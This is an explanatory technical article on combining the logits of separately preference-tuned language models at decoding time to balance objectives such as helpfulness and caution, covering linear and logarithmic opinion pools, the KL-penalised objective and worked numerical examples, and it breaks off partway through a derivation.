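# Combining the output distributions of separately aligned language models to serve several objectives

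## What is being combined, and why combine models at all?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one small piece at a time. After training a model on a great deal of text, developers usually tune it further so that its responses have some quality people want, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or brevity. These qualities can conflict. One way to deal with this is to tune a separate model for each quality, run the models side by side, and blend their predictions for each next piece of text. Changing the proportions of the blend changes the balance between the qualities without further training.

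Generating text from a trained model is called decoding, so alignment done at this stage is called decoding-time alignment. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the version with several objectives multi-objective decoding (MOD) in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*.

### Next-token distributions and logits

A language model reads the text so far as a string of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then computes one number for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens of thousands of them. These numbers are the logits. A higher logit means a more likely next token, but logits are not probabilities: they can be negative, and they add up to nothing in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If h_v is the logit of token v, then

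π(v) = exp(h_v) / Σ_u exp(h_u),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Multiplying these next-token probabilities together gives the probability of a complete response y to a prompt x:

π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) · π(y_2 | x, y_1) · π(y_3 | x, y_1, y_2) · …

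A language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses is called a policy, a term borrowed from reinforcement learning.

Blending works on logits, and a little algebra shows why that is legitimate. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives log π(v) = h_v − c, where c = log Σ_u exp(h_u). The number c differs from model to model and from step to step, but at any one step it is the same for every token. So for two models with weights w_1 and w_2,

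w_1 log π_1(v) + w_2 log π_2(v) = w_1 h_1(v) + w_2 h_2(v) − (w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2).

The bracket does not depend on v. Subtracting the same amount from every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, because the common factor cancels between numerator and denominator. A weighted average of logits therefore gives the same probabilities as a weighted average of log-probabilities. Those probabilities are π_1(v) to the power w_1 times π_2(v) to the power w_2, rescaled to sum to one, which is called a geometric mixture. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove the identity for a blend of a tuned model with the model it started from in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*.

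### Rewards, and the model that training starts from

The models being combined have each been preference-tuned, which means trained to produce responses that earn a high reward. The reward R(x, y) is a number measuring how well response y to prompt x meets one objective. Nobody knows how to write a formula for helpfulness, so developers show annotators two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a second neural network, the reward model, to the answers. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that annotators prefer one response depends only on the difference in reward. A response whose reward is higher by d is preferred with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), so a response with a one-point lead is preferred about 73% of the time.

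Pushing a model towards the highest score and nothing else works badly. The reward model is an approximation, and it is reliable only on text resembling what it was fitted to. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes what over-optimised models produce: repeated text, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters, confident padding that scores well and helps no one. Developers therefore begin with a model that already answers sensibly, keep a frozen copy of it, and charge the new model for moving away from the copy. The frozen copy is the reference model, π_ref. The standard objective, in the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take over from earlier work, is to find the policy π that maximises

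(average reward of responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it becomes large when the tuned model π puts a lot of probability on responses that the reference model π_ref considers unlikely. If there are only two responses, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 while the tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives 0.51 instead, so KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The order used here, with the tuned model first, is called reverse KL. According to Lambert, most implementations as of 2026 use this penalty.

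The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and if β is too large, the tuning achieves little. With a small β, the policy can move much further to increase its reward, which leads to the failures just described. A good value lies in between and has to be found by trial and error. Liu and colleagues describe a 2020 summarisation experiment in which human judges liked the summaries better as the trained models moved away from their starting point, but liked them less when the models moved further still.

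Most of the models in research on blending were trained with one of two algorithms. One, proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples responses from the current policy, scores them using the reward model's output minus the KL penalty, and raises the probability of tokens that led to better scores than expected. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score, and clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability much in a single update.

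Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the annotators' pairs, without a separate reward model or responses sampled during training. It increases the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same penalised objective that PPO optimises.

### Few objectives, many balances

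A tuning run of this kind produces a policy for one reward, but people want different things from the same model. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) point out in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* that a longer answer can be more helpful but less concise, and that an answer with every possible caution can be of little use. The usual way to express a particular balance is a weighted sum of rewards, Σ_i w_i R_i, with nonnegative weights that sum to one.

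The trouble is that users might ask for any of an unlimited number of weightings, even though Shi and colleagues put the usual number of objectives below five. Even if weights vary only in steps of one tenth, two objectives allow 11 weightings, three allow 66 and four allow 286.

Some pairs of objectives need no balancing. Tsoi and Dönmez counted how often two objectives favoured different responses in the same pair. In a dataset with human ratings, helpfulness and correctness disagreed in under 3% of response pairs, and a single tuned model improved on both whatever the weights. Helpfulness and brevity disagreed in 77%, and in the main experiment no weighting improved both. In a second dataset, rated by GPT-4, the objectives looked compatible by this count, yet no tuned model improved on both. Much of that apparent conflict came from long, repetitive responses that lowered the scores. An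 adjustable balance is therefore useful when objectives really conflict, but it isn't always easy to tell in advance which ones do.

There are three main alternatives to blending outputs:

- Retraining on the weighted reward produces a model optimised for exactly the balance in question, at the price of a new training run for every balance.
- Parameter averaging, known as "rewarded soups", trains one model per objective and averages the numbers inside the networks, which gives a single model to run but requires networks of identical design and with a common starting point.
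- A conditioned model takes the weights as part of its input, for instance as an opening line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and learns during training to respond to them.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026) give the most recent comparison of training times in *Which Preferences to Train On?*. They tuned a seven-billion-parameter model for harmlessness and helpfulness. Retraining for eleven balances of the two objectives took 102 hours on an A100 graphics processor. Training two single-objective models for parameter averaging took 18.5 hours, and training their own conditioned model, MAESTRO, took 9. They did not run MOD, but it needs the same sort of single-objective models as parameter averaging, so its training time should be close to 18.5 hours.

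That is a strong argument against retraining for every balance, but not for choosing blending over a conditioned model, which took even less compute and, on the assistant tasks in the same study, matched or beat per-balance retraining. The case for blending has to rest on flexibility. A conditioned model needs all the reward models during training, and a new objective normally means training again, although Lee and colleagues found that changing only the opening line mostly adapted their model to a second pair of objectives. Blending can start from existing models, made by different people for different purposes, without access to the rewards behind them. It can also combine networks of different sizes, whose parameters cannot be averaged. Shi and colleagues, for example, combined two general assistants of 13 billion parameters with a coding model of 7 billion.

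Separately tuned specialists are also becoming more common inside AI companies. Lambert describes recent training recipes in which developers tune several specialists, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and then train one final model to imitate them all. These models specialize in skills more than in tastes. The imitation step also fixes how much each specialist contributes, whereas blending their outputs at generation time keeps that adjustable.

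### One step with two models and three words

Suppose a user asks, "Can I take these two medicines together?" One model was tuned for helpfulness and another for caution. For simplicity, their shared vocabulary has only three words: "Yes", "Usually" and "Ask" (as in "Ask a pharmacist"). Given the question, each model produces a logit for each word, and the program averages the two sets of logits with equal weights. The numbers in this example are invented.

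| | Yes | Usually | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful model, logits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Helpful model, probabilities | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Cautious model, logits | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Cautious model, probabilities | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Average of the logits | 1.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Blend, probabilities | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The last row is the softmax of the row above it. Averaging log-probabilities instead of logits would give −1.72, −1.22 and −1.47. Each is 3.22 lower than the corresponding averaged logit, so the softmax would give the same last row.

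If the program takes the most probable word, the response begins with "Usually", although the helpful model alone would most likely have begun with "Yes" and the cautious one with "Ask". Both models then compute their next logits from the same text, which is the question followed by "Usually". The program averages the two new sets of logits, picks the second word, and repeats the process. Real vocabularies include a token that marks the end of a response, and the loop stops when the program picks it.

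With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for caution, the blended probabilities become 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and the response begins with "Yes". With the weights reversed, they become 0.10, 0.41 and 0.49, and the response begins with "Ask". The models are the same in all three cases. The weights can differ between users or change partway through a response.

Averaging logits has a theoretical justification that most other ways of blending models lack. If each model is the exact optimum of its own penalised objective, and all the objectives use the same β and reference model, then the geometric mixture of the models' probabilities for complete responses is the exact optimum for the weighted reward. Averaging logits word by word approximates this mixture.

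### What it takes to run

The program needs each model's full set of logits or probabilities at every step. Anyone who runs open models on their own hardware has these. A commercial service that returns only finished text can't be used because it doesn't provide them.

The models must also share a vocabulary so that the program adds scores for the same token, but they can differ in size and design.

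Combining two models also takes twice the memory and decoding time of running one, as Liu and colleagues note of their own method. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills about 14 gigabytes, so three fill about 42. Memory is easier to reduce than decoding time. Many tuned models consist of the original network plus a small add-on called a low-rank adapter (LoRA), so one copy of the network can serve all the objectives, each with its own adapter. Shi and colleagues either used adapters in this way or spread the models over several machines. Neither approach reduces computation, because each objective still requires its own pass through a network for every token.

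For heavy use at one fixed setting, the extra computation needed to run several models together soon exceeds that of a training run. Liu and colleagues suggest using blending to search for a good setting, then training a single model at that setting and running it alone. They were adjusting β rather than the balance between objectives, but the approach would suit objective weights equally well.

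## Why multiply probabilities instead of averaging them?

Averaging logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. A more obvious method is to average the probabilities themselves. Statisticians compared the two methods long before anyone had language models to combine, because they wanted to merge the forecasts of several human experts into one. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveyed an already extensive literature.

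Write Q_1, …, Q_n for the distributions to combine, which may come from experts or from models, and let the weights w_i be non-negative and sum to one. The linear opinion pool is the weighted average, or arithmetic mixture:

A(y) = Σ_i w_i Q_i(y).

The logarithmic opinion pool is the geometric mixture:

G(y) = (1/Z) · Π_i Q_i(y)^{w_i}, where Z = Σ_y Π_i Q_i(y)^{w_i}.

The averages in the first formula add up to 1, but the products in the second may not, so the formula divides them by their sum, Z. Z, also known as the Chernoff coefficient, is 1 when all the distributions are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge.

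Suppose two models with equal weights choose between a blunt answer, a qualified answer and a refusal. The probabilities are invented.

| | Blunt | Qualified | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q_1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Q_2 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Linear pool | 0.455 | 0.09 | 0.455 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

For the logarithmic pool, the square root of 0.90 × 0.01 is about 0.095, and the square root of 0.09 × 0.09 is 0.09. The three values are therefore 0.095, 0.09 and 0.095. Dividing each by their sum Z, about 0.28, gives the last row.

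Both models give the qualified answer a probability of 9%, and averaging keeps it at 9%. Multiplying raises it to 32%, because it is the only answer that neither model almost rules out. Hinton (1999) points out in *Products of Experts* that sampling from an arithmetic mixture is the same as picking one of the models at random and sampling from it. In this example, that produces an answer that one of the two models almost rules out nine times in ten.

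### Closest on average, in two directions

Each pool is the distribution closest, on average, to the ones it combines, where closeness is measured by KL divergence. The two pools differ in the direction of that divergence.

The geometric mixture minimises Σ_i w_i KL(P‖Q_i) over all distributions P. Heskes, in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*, defines the pool this way and finds the formula with a Lagrange multiplier, but rearranging the sum is enough. Because the weights sum to one,

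Σ_i w_i KL(P‖Q_i) = Σ_y P(y) · [log P(y) − Σ_i w_i log Q_i(y)].

The weighted sum of logarithms on the right is the logarithm of Π_i Q_i(y)^{w_i}, which equals Z · G(y). Therefore

Σ_i w_i KL(P‖Q_i) = KL(P‖G) − log Z.

Z does not depend on P, and KL(P‖G) reaches its lowest value, zero, only at P = G, so the minimum is there.

The arithmetic mixture minimises the same sum with the distributions swapped, Σ_i w_i KL(Q_i‖P). The only part of this sum that depends on P is −Σ_i w_i Σ_y Q_i(y) log P(y), which is −Σ_y A(y) log P(y). Adding and subtracting Σ_y A(y) log A(y) gives

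Σ_i w_i KL(Q_i‖P) = Σ_i w_i KL(Q_i‖A) + KL(A‖P),

and the minimum is at P = A.

In the example, each pool wins by its own measure:

| | Average KL from pool to models | Average KL from models to pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 1.43 | 0.58 |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.27 | 0.73 |

Minimising KL(P‖Q_i) pushes P away from outputs to which any of the models assigns very low probability. Minimising KL(Q_i‖P) makes P cover the outputs that each model often produces, because this divergence is large when P gives them too little probability. In *And, Or, and the Two KL Projections*, Ortega (2024) describes the two minimisations as AND and OR operations on distributions, respectively. The KL penalty in preference tuning has the new model as its first argument, as in KL(P‖Q_i), which is why the geometric mixture is the optimal policy for a weighted sum of rewards.

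Heskes also shows how much the logarithmic pool gains from disagreement. Let T be any target distribution, such as the true frequencies of the outcomes. Then

KL(T‖G) = Σ_i w_i KL(T‖Q_i) − log(1/Z).

The pool's error is the average error of its members minus log(1/Z), which is never negative. For the two models above, this reduction is 1.27 whatever the target is. The linear pool's error also never exceeds its members' average error, although Heskes notes that the formula for its reduction is more complicated. Neither result guarantees that a pool beats its best member.

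### A family with both pools in it

The two pools are special cases of a more general formula. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, measure closeness with the α-divergence,

D_α(P‖Q) = [1 − Σ_y P(y)^α Q(y)^{1−α}] / [α(1 − α)],

which approaches KL(P‖Q) as α approaches 1 and KL(Q‖P) as α approaches 0. They prove that, for positive weights and any α other than 0 and 1, exactly one distribution minimises Σ_i w_i D_α(P‖Q_i). It is the generalised mean

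P(y) = (1/Z) · [Σ_i w_i Q_i(y)^τ]^{1/τ}, with τ = 1 − α,

where Z is again whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof sets the derivative of the weighted sum to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one. This requires P(y)^{−τ} · Σ_i w_i Q_i(y)^τ to have the same value for every y, and solving for P(y) gives the formula. Since the weighted sum of divergences is strictly convex in P, there is no other minimum.

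Setting τ to 1 gives the linear pool, and letting τ approach 0 gives the logarithmic pool. At the extremes of τ, the formula takes the smallest or largest probability that any model assigns to each outcome. The results for the two models in the example are as follows.

| τ | Kind of mean | Blunt | Qualified | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | minimum | 0.091 | 0.818 | 0.091 |
| −1 | harmonic | 0.153 | 0.695 | 0.153 |
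| 0 | geometric | 0.339 | 0.322 | 0.339 |
| 0.5 | between the two pools | 0.430 | 0.141 | 0.430 |
| 1 | arithmetic | 0.455 | 0.090 | 0.455 |
| 2 | quadratic | 0.467 | 0.066 | 0.467 |
| +∞ | maximum | 0.476 | 0.048 | 0.476 |

Chan and colleagues call blends with τ ≤ 0 consensus-seeking, because an outcome has zero probability under the blend if any model gives it zero probability. They call blends with τ > 0 coverage-seeking, because any outcome that is possible under one model remains possible under the blend. The geometric mixture is the mildest consensus-seeking blend. In the example, it does not quite make the qualified answer the most likely one, but it would if both models gave that answer 10% instead of 9%, with the extra percentage point taken from each model's most likely answer.

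The mathematics predates its use on language models. Nielsen's *α-centroids and α-barycenters of probability measures* (2008) summarises a 2007 paper in which Shun-ichi Amari proved that weighted means of this kind minimise average α-divergence. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) derives the same family for pooling continuous distributions. *Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (2026) uses the blend at τ = 0.5, where the divergence is the same in both directions, instead of either classical pool.

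### The veto

In practice, the two pools differ most when one model strongly disagrees with the others. Suppose three models have equal weights, and two give a response a probability of 0.5 while the third gives it one in a million. The arithmetic average is 0.33, while the geometric average, before normalisation, is 0.006.

This veto is often desirable when combining objectives. If a model tuned for harmlessness has made a dangerous response very unlikely, a helpful model that favours the response cannot easily make it likely again. But every model in the blend has a veto, so a helpful model that gives refusals almost no probability can suppress them too. Heskes regards the veto as a drawback only if the individual distributions are not carefully estimated. That concern applies to language models, whose estimates of very small probabilities may be poor, and an error in one model's estimate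 can suppress a good response.

The weights soften a model's ability to veto a token by giving it a low probability. A probability of one in a million contributes a factor of 0.01 at a weight of one third, but about 0.25 at a weight of 0.1. Only a probability of exactly zero rules a token out completely, and softmax never produces a zero from finite logits.

### Updating before or after pooling

One classical argument for choosing τ = 0 from the family of generalised means concerns new evidence. Suppose a newspaper merges two weather forecasts, and then a barometer reading arrives that both forecasters interpret in the same way. The newspaper could update its merged forecast, or it could ask the forecasters to update theirs and merge them again. It would be awkward if the two procedures gave different answers. Pools that avoid this problem are called "externally Bayesian", a name that Genest,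 McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, trace to a 1964 paper by Albert Madansky.

The linear pool does not have this property. Suppose the three outcomes in the example are now sun, cloud and rain, and the barometer reading is one tenth as likely before rain as before sun or cloud. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the reading and rescales the results to sum to one. The probability of sun is 0.77 if the newspaper averages the forecasts before updating, but 0.48 if the forecasters update first. The results differ because the first forecaster, who had nearly ruled out rain, gave this reading a higher probability than the second did, and averaging the updated forecasts with fixed weights ignores that.

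With the logarithmic pool, the answer is 0.49 in either order. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, give the short proof. If L(y) is the likelihood of the evidence under outcome y, updating every distribution before pooling gives

Π_i [Q_i(y) L(y)]^{w_i} = L(y) · Π_i Q_i(y)^{w_i},

up to a constant, because the weights sum to one. The right-hand side is the pooled distribution after the same update.

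Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian formula. Dietrich and List value the property itself more than the uniqueness result, which depends on conditions they call technical and not independently compelling. Without those conditions, the weights may also vary with the opinions in certain systematic ways.

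For language models, L can be any factor that depends only on the prompt and the response, such as a filter that makes responses containing home addresses a thousand times less likely. A developer can apply the filter to every model or once to the geometric mixture of complete responses, with the same result. Conditioning on text that has already been generated works the same way, because it rules out all responses that begin differently. The result is still a geometric mixture of the models' distributions over complete continuations, with the original weights. In an arithmetic mixture, the weights would have to shift towards the models that gave the opening a higher probability.

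### Exponents that add up to more than one

Dietrich and List also explain that the argument from updating fails unless the experts all have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. Suppose each member of a climate panel has private evidence that raises their probability for the same event from a much lower value to 0.9. The combined evidence is stronger than any one member's, so the panel's probability should be above 0.9, but logarithmic and linear pools both return exactly 0.9. For such cases, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities without taking a root, and including a further factor for any background information the experts share.

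In machine learning, Hinton arrived at the same kind of formula with the product of experts, which multiplies the probabilities from several models, all with an exponent of 1, and rescales the result. If two models each give an outcome a probability of 0.8 and the alternative 0.2, their geometric mixture is also 0.8 and 0.2, but their product is 0.64 and 0.04, which rescales to 0.94 and 0.06.

The method was designed to produce this sharpening. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) gives the example of face images, which take about 35 numbers to describe. A mixture can't be more precise than the models in it, and each model has to be vague to cover its share of the possibilities. In a product, each model can constrain one property tightly and most others loosely. One model of English sentences might give low probability to sentences whose tenses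 don't agree, and another to sentences whose subjects don't match their verbs, so only sentences that satisfy both keep a high probability.

If the exponents keep their proportions but add up to s, the result is the logarithmic pool raised to the power s and rescaled. This is equivalent to multiplying the weighted average of the logits by s before applying softmax. Values of s above 1 sharpen the distribution, and values below 1 flatten it. Sharpening changes little where the pool's probabilities are nearly equal. In the first example, setting both exponents to 1 gives the three answers probabilities of 0.345, 0.310 and 0.345.

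Single-objective models fit neither the panel nor Hinton's experts very well, because they do not hold evidence about some fact and nobody trained them to work as a product. Hinton trains all the experts together, and when he considers starting from separately trained models, he says their distributions must first be raised to a fractional power. Keeping the sum of the exponents at one also matters when the models share a starting point. If each model is the reference multiplied by some adjustment, π_i = π_ref · L_i, then exponents that sum to one leave exactly one copy of π_ref in the blend. With exponents of 1, a blend of three models contains π_ref cubed, so it exaggerates every habit of the reference model, including those unrelated to the objectives.

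*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy, 2025) combines a large model with two small ones to make the large model behave as if it lacked certain knowledge. The exponents are 1, α and −α, which sum to one even though one of them is negative. The proof that the geometric mixture minimises the weighted sum of KL(P‖Q_i) still works, since it requires only that the weights sum to one.

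### The case for averaging

In a linear pool, unlike a logarithmic one, the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that the members give to that event. Dietrich and List report a theorem from the early 1980s that, with more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only ones that have this property and also leave a unanimous opinion unchanged. If the qualified answer and the refusal in the first example count as a single outcome, "not blunt", the linear pool still gives the blunt answer 0.455, but the logarithmic pool's figure falls from 0.34 to 0.23, although neither model has changed. This sensitivity to grouping matters for text because a next-token probability is itself a total over every response that continues with that token. As a result, blending token by token only approximates the geometric mixture of complete responses.

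Averaging is also much easier to do exactly, because it doesn't need the normalising sum Z, which for complete responses runs over every text the models could write. To sample from the arithmetic mixture, a program can choose one model at random according to the weights and have it write the whole response, which takes no more computation than running that model alone. Hinton acknowledges that products are hard to sample from.

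Averaging preserves outcomes that only one model favours, which is useful if the aim is variety or if the models are right in different ways. Suppose the blunt answer and the refusal in the example were two good answers in different words, and the qualified answer were an evasion that both models are slightly prone to. Averaging would produce the evasion 9% of the time, compared with 32% for multiplying. Agreement between models is a good sign only if they are more likely to agree on good responses than on bad ones.

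According to Chan and colleagues, the main limitation of averaging is that an arithmetic mixture of complete responses cannot have higher expected accuracy than its best member, because its expected accuracy is the weighted average of its members' accuracies. Their proof works for any score that depends only on the prompt and the response, including a weighted sum of rewards. A geometric mixture can score above its best member or below its worst. In their experiments, the consensus-seeking blends generally did better than averaging.

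With several objectives, how the mixture reaches its average is perhaps a bigger problem than the ceiling. A user who asks for 80% helpfulness and 20% caution presumably wants some caution in every answer. An arithmetic mixture would instead take one answer in five from the cautious model and the rest from the helpful one.

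## Why is the optimal policy for a weighted sum of rewards a geometric mixture?

Suppose a developer wants the policy that maximises 0.8 times a helpfulness reward plus 0.2 times a harmlessness reward, with the usual KL penalty. Finding this policy ordinarily requires a training run, but a developer who already has the optimal policy for each reward alone can calculate it from those. To show this, we solve the training problem for a single reward, use the solution to write the reward in terms of its optimal policy, and then take the weighted sum of the rewards.

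### The optimum for one reward

Fix a prompt x and leave it out of the notation. Training averages over many prompts, but a policy can have a different distribution for each, so the best policy on average is also the best for every prompt separately. For reward R_i, the quantity to maximise is

J_i(π) = Σ_y π(y) R_i(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Rafailov and colleagues solve this by rewriting it as a single KL divergence. Since R_i(y) equals β log exp(R_i(y)/β), the two sums combine:

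J_i(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R_i(y)/β))].

This would be −β times a KL divergence if the expression under π(y) were a probability distribution, but its values do not add up to one. Dividing by their total fixes that. It is convenient to write the total as exp(V_i/β), which means that

V_i = β log Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(R_i(y)/β).

The rescaled distribution is

π_i(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((R_i(y) − V_i)/β),

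and the objective becomes

J_i(π) = V_i − β KL(π ‖ π_i).

V_i does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π = π_i and positive otherwise. So π_i is the only optimum, and its score is V_i. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising text at generation time, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, and the strict concavity of the objective also shows that the optimum is unique.

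Optimal tuning multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(R_i/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one response's reward exceeds another's by β, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e, about 2.7.

V_i is the soft value of the prompt, which is the best penalised reward that any policy can achieve on it. When β is very large, V_i is close to the reference model's average reward, because the penalty keeps the policy close to that model. When β is very small, V_i is close to the highest reward of any response.

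*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states the conditions for this result. The reference and candidate policies must all give positive probability to the same responses, and the sums must be finite. Softmax policies meet the first condition because softmax probabilities are always positive.

### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π_i and rearranging gives

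R_i(y) = V_i + β log [π_i(y) / π_ref(y)].

Anyone who has an optimally tuned model and its reference can therefore compute the reward used in tuning, up to the constant V_i, without the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this equation.

The unknown constant does not matter, as Rafailov and colleagues prove that the optimal policy stays the same when a reward changes by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Human comparisons could not determine such a constant anyway, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward. The scale of a reward does matter, since doubling R_i changes the policy unless β is also doubled.

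The equation also applies to models trained without a reward. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, point out that any tuned model is the exact optimum for the reward β log(π/π_ref). This implicit reward may differ from the one the developers had in mind.

### Adding the rewards up

Now take the weighted sum of the rewards and substitute the expression for each R_i. Writing W for the sum of the weights,

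Σ_i w_i R_i(y) = Σ_i w_i V_i + β Σ_i w_i log π_i(y) − β W log π_ref(y).

The optimal policy for this combined reward, π_w, follows from the same rule as before: divide the reward by β, exponentiate, multiply by π_ref and rescale. The terms with V_i are the same for every response, so rescaling removes them. What remains is

π_w(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−W) · Π_i π_i(y)^(w_i).

If the weights sum to one, the exponent of π_ref is zero and the reference disappears:

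π_w(y) = (1/Z) · Π_i π_i(y)^(w_i).

This is the geometric mixture, and Z is the Chernoff coefficient of the single-objective models.

When the weights sum to 1, the weighted product of the single-objective models contains exactly one factor of π_ref, as the optimal policy does. If a developer instead adds two rewards with a weight of 1 each, the product contains two factors of π_ref, so the formula divides by π_ref once.

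Liu and colleagues derive the general form in an appendix, and Shi and colleagues prove the case W = 1 as part of a theorem that also covers other penalties. The algebra also holds for negative weights, provided that the sum Z stays finite. A negative weight moves the blend away from whatever the corresponding model's tuning encouraged.

Mitchell and colleagues had already used the idea in 2023. They tuned two copies of Llama-2-7B with DPO, one on helpfulness comparisons and the other on harmlessness comparisons, and mixed the two implicit rewards in varying proportions at generation time. GPT-4 graded the responses to prompts from a public dialogue dataset. Changing the proportions moved the results along a smooth curve from more helpful to less harmful, without retraining.

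### One tuned model and its reference

The general form is already useful with a single tuned model. Setting the only weight to λ gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−λ) · π_1(y)^λ.

This is the optimal policy for the reward λR_1 with penalty strength β. Dividing both by λ changes nothing, so it is also the optimal policy for R_1 itself with penalty strength β/λ. Liu and colleagues call the method decoding-time realignment (DeRa). It lets a developer try out different penalty strengths after training at only one. In practice the program applies the formula to each next token, where it becomes

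softmax[λ h_1 + (1 − λ) h_ref],

with h_1 and h_ref standing for the two models' logits.

For example, suppose the reference gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and tuning changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, raising the odds from 1 to 4. Setting λ = 0.5, which is equivalent to doubling the penalty, gives odds of 2 (the square root of 4) and probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. Setting λ = 2, which is equivalent to halving the penalty, gives odds of 16 (the square of 4) and probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06.

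Values of λ above 1 are valid in theory, although they give the reference a negative exponent. They also magnify training errors, because λ multiplies any error in log(π_1/π_ref) for a given response.

For λ between 0 and 1, DeRa is a special case of combining objectives. It blends two models, one of which is the reference, the optimal policy for a reward of zero everywhere. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, later trained a single model to imitate the DeRa blend, which avoids running two. They started from a small reasoning model and a further-tuned version of it that used 34% fewer tokens on three mathematics benchmarks. The model trained to imitate the blend at λ = 2 used 42% fewer, with similar accuracy.

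### Four possible answers

The theorem can be checked by hand on a small example with invented rewards. A user asks what inflation is, and the only possible responses are a textbook definition, a cartoon analogy, a plain explanation and an off-topic reply. R_1 measures accuracy and R_2 measures simplicity. The reference policy gives each response a probability of 0.25, β is 1 and the weights are equal.

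| | Textbook | Cartoon | Plain | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R_1 (accuracy) | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| R_2 (simplicity) | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Weighted reward | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| π_1 | 0.533 | 0.072 | 0.323 | 0.072 |
| π_2 | 0.072 | 0.533 | 0.323 | 0.072 |
| Geometric mixture | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.410 | 0.092 |
| Arithmetic mixture | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.323 | 0.072 |

For π_1, the exponentials of the rewards are 7.39, 1, 4.48 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 13.87, gives the probabilities. The reference is uniform, so it cancels out.

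For the geometric mixture, the square root of 0.533 × 0.072 is 0.196, so the four products are 0.196, 0.196, 0.323 and 0.072. They sum to 0.787, and dividing by this sum gives the row in the table. Direct optimisation of the weighted reward does not use the single-objective models. The exponentials of 1, 1, 1.5 and 0 are 2.72, 2.72, 4.48 and 1, and dividing them by their sum, 10.92, gives the same four probabilities.

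The plain explanation is not the most probable answer under either model, but the geometric mixture raises its probability from 0.323 to 0.410, while the arithmetic mixture leaves it at 0.323. If the plain explanation were slightly worse, only the geometric mixture would rank it first. The geometric mixture does so whenever the explanation's two rewards are above 1, which is the weighted reward of the textbook and cartoon answers. The arithmetic mixture does so only if they are above about 1.43.

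The off-topic reply's probability also rises, from 0.072 to 0.092. Whenever all the models give a response the same probability, the geometric mixture divides that probability by Z, whether the response is good or bad. Here the mixture moves some probability from the textbook and cartoon answers to other responses, including this one. The off-topic reply is still much less likely than under the reference.

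The weighted objective gives each policy a score:

| | Expected weighted reward | KL from reference | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.875 | 0 | 0.875 |
| π_1 or π_2 alone | 1.089 | 0.307 | 0.783 |
| Arithmetic mixture | 1.089 | 0.108 | 0.981 |
| Geometric mixture | 1.114 | 0.110 | 1.004 |

(Each entry is rounded separately.) Either specialist alone scores worse than the untuned reference. It raises the weighted reward but moves far from the reference, and much of that movement serves only one of the two objectives. The arithmetic mixture comes fairly close to the optimum in this example, which is not surprising with so few responses and such a large β.

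### The price of disagreement

A second proof of the theorem also shows how much the objectives cost each other. Because the weights sum to one, the weighted objective is the weighted sum of the separate objectives, with the penalty counted exactly once. Each of those equals V_i − β KL(π‖π_i), so

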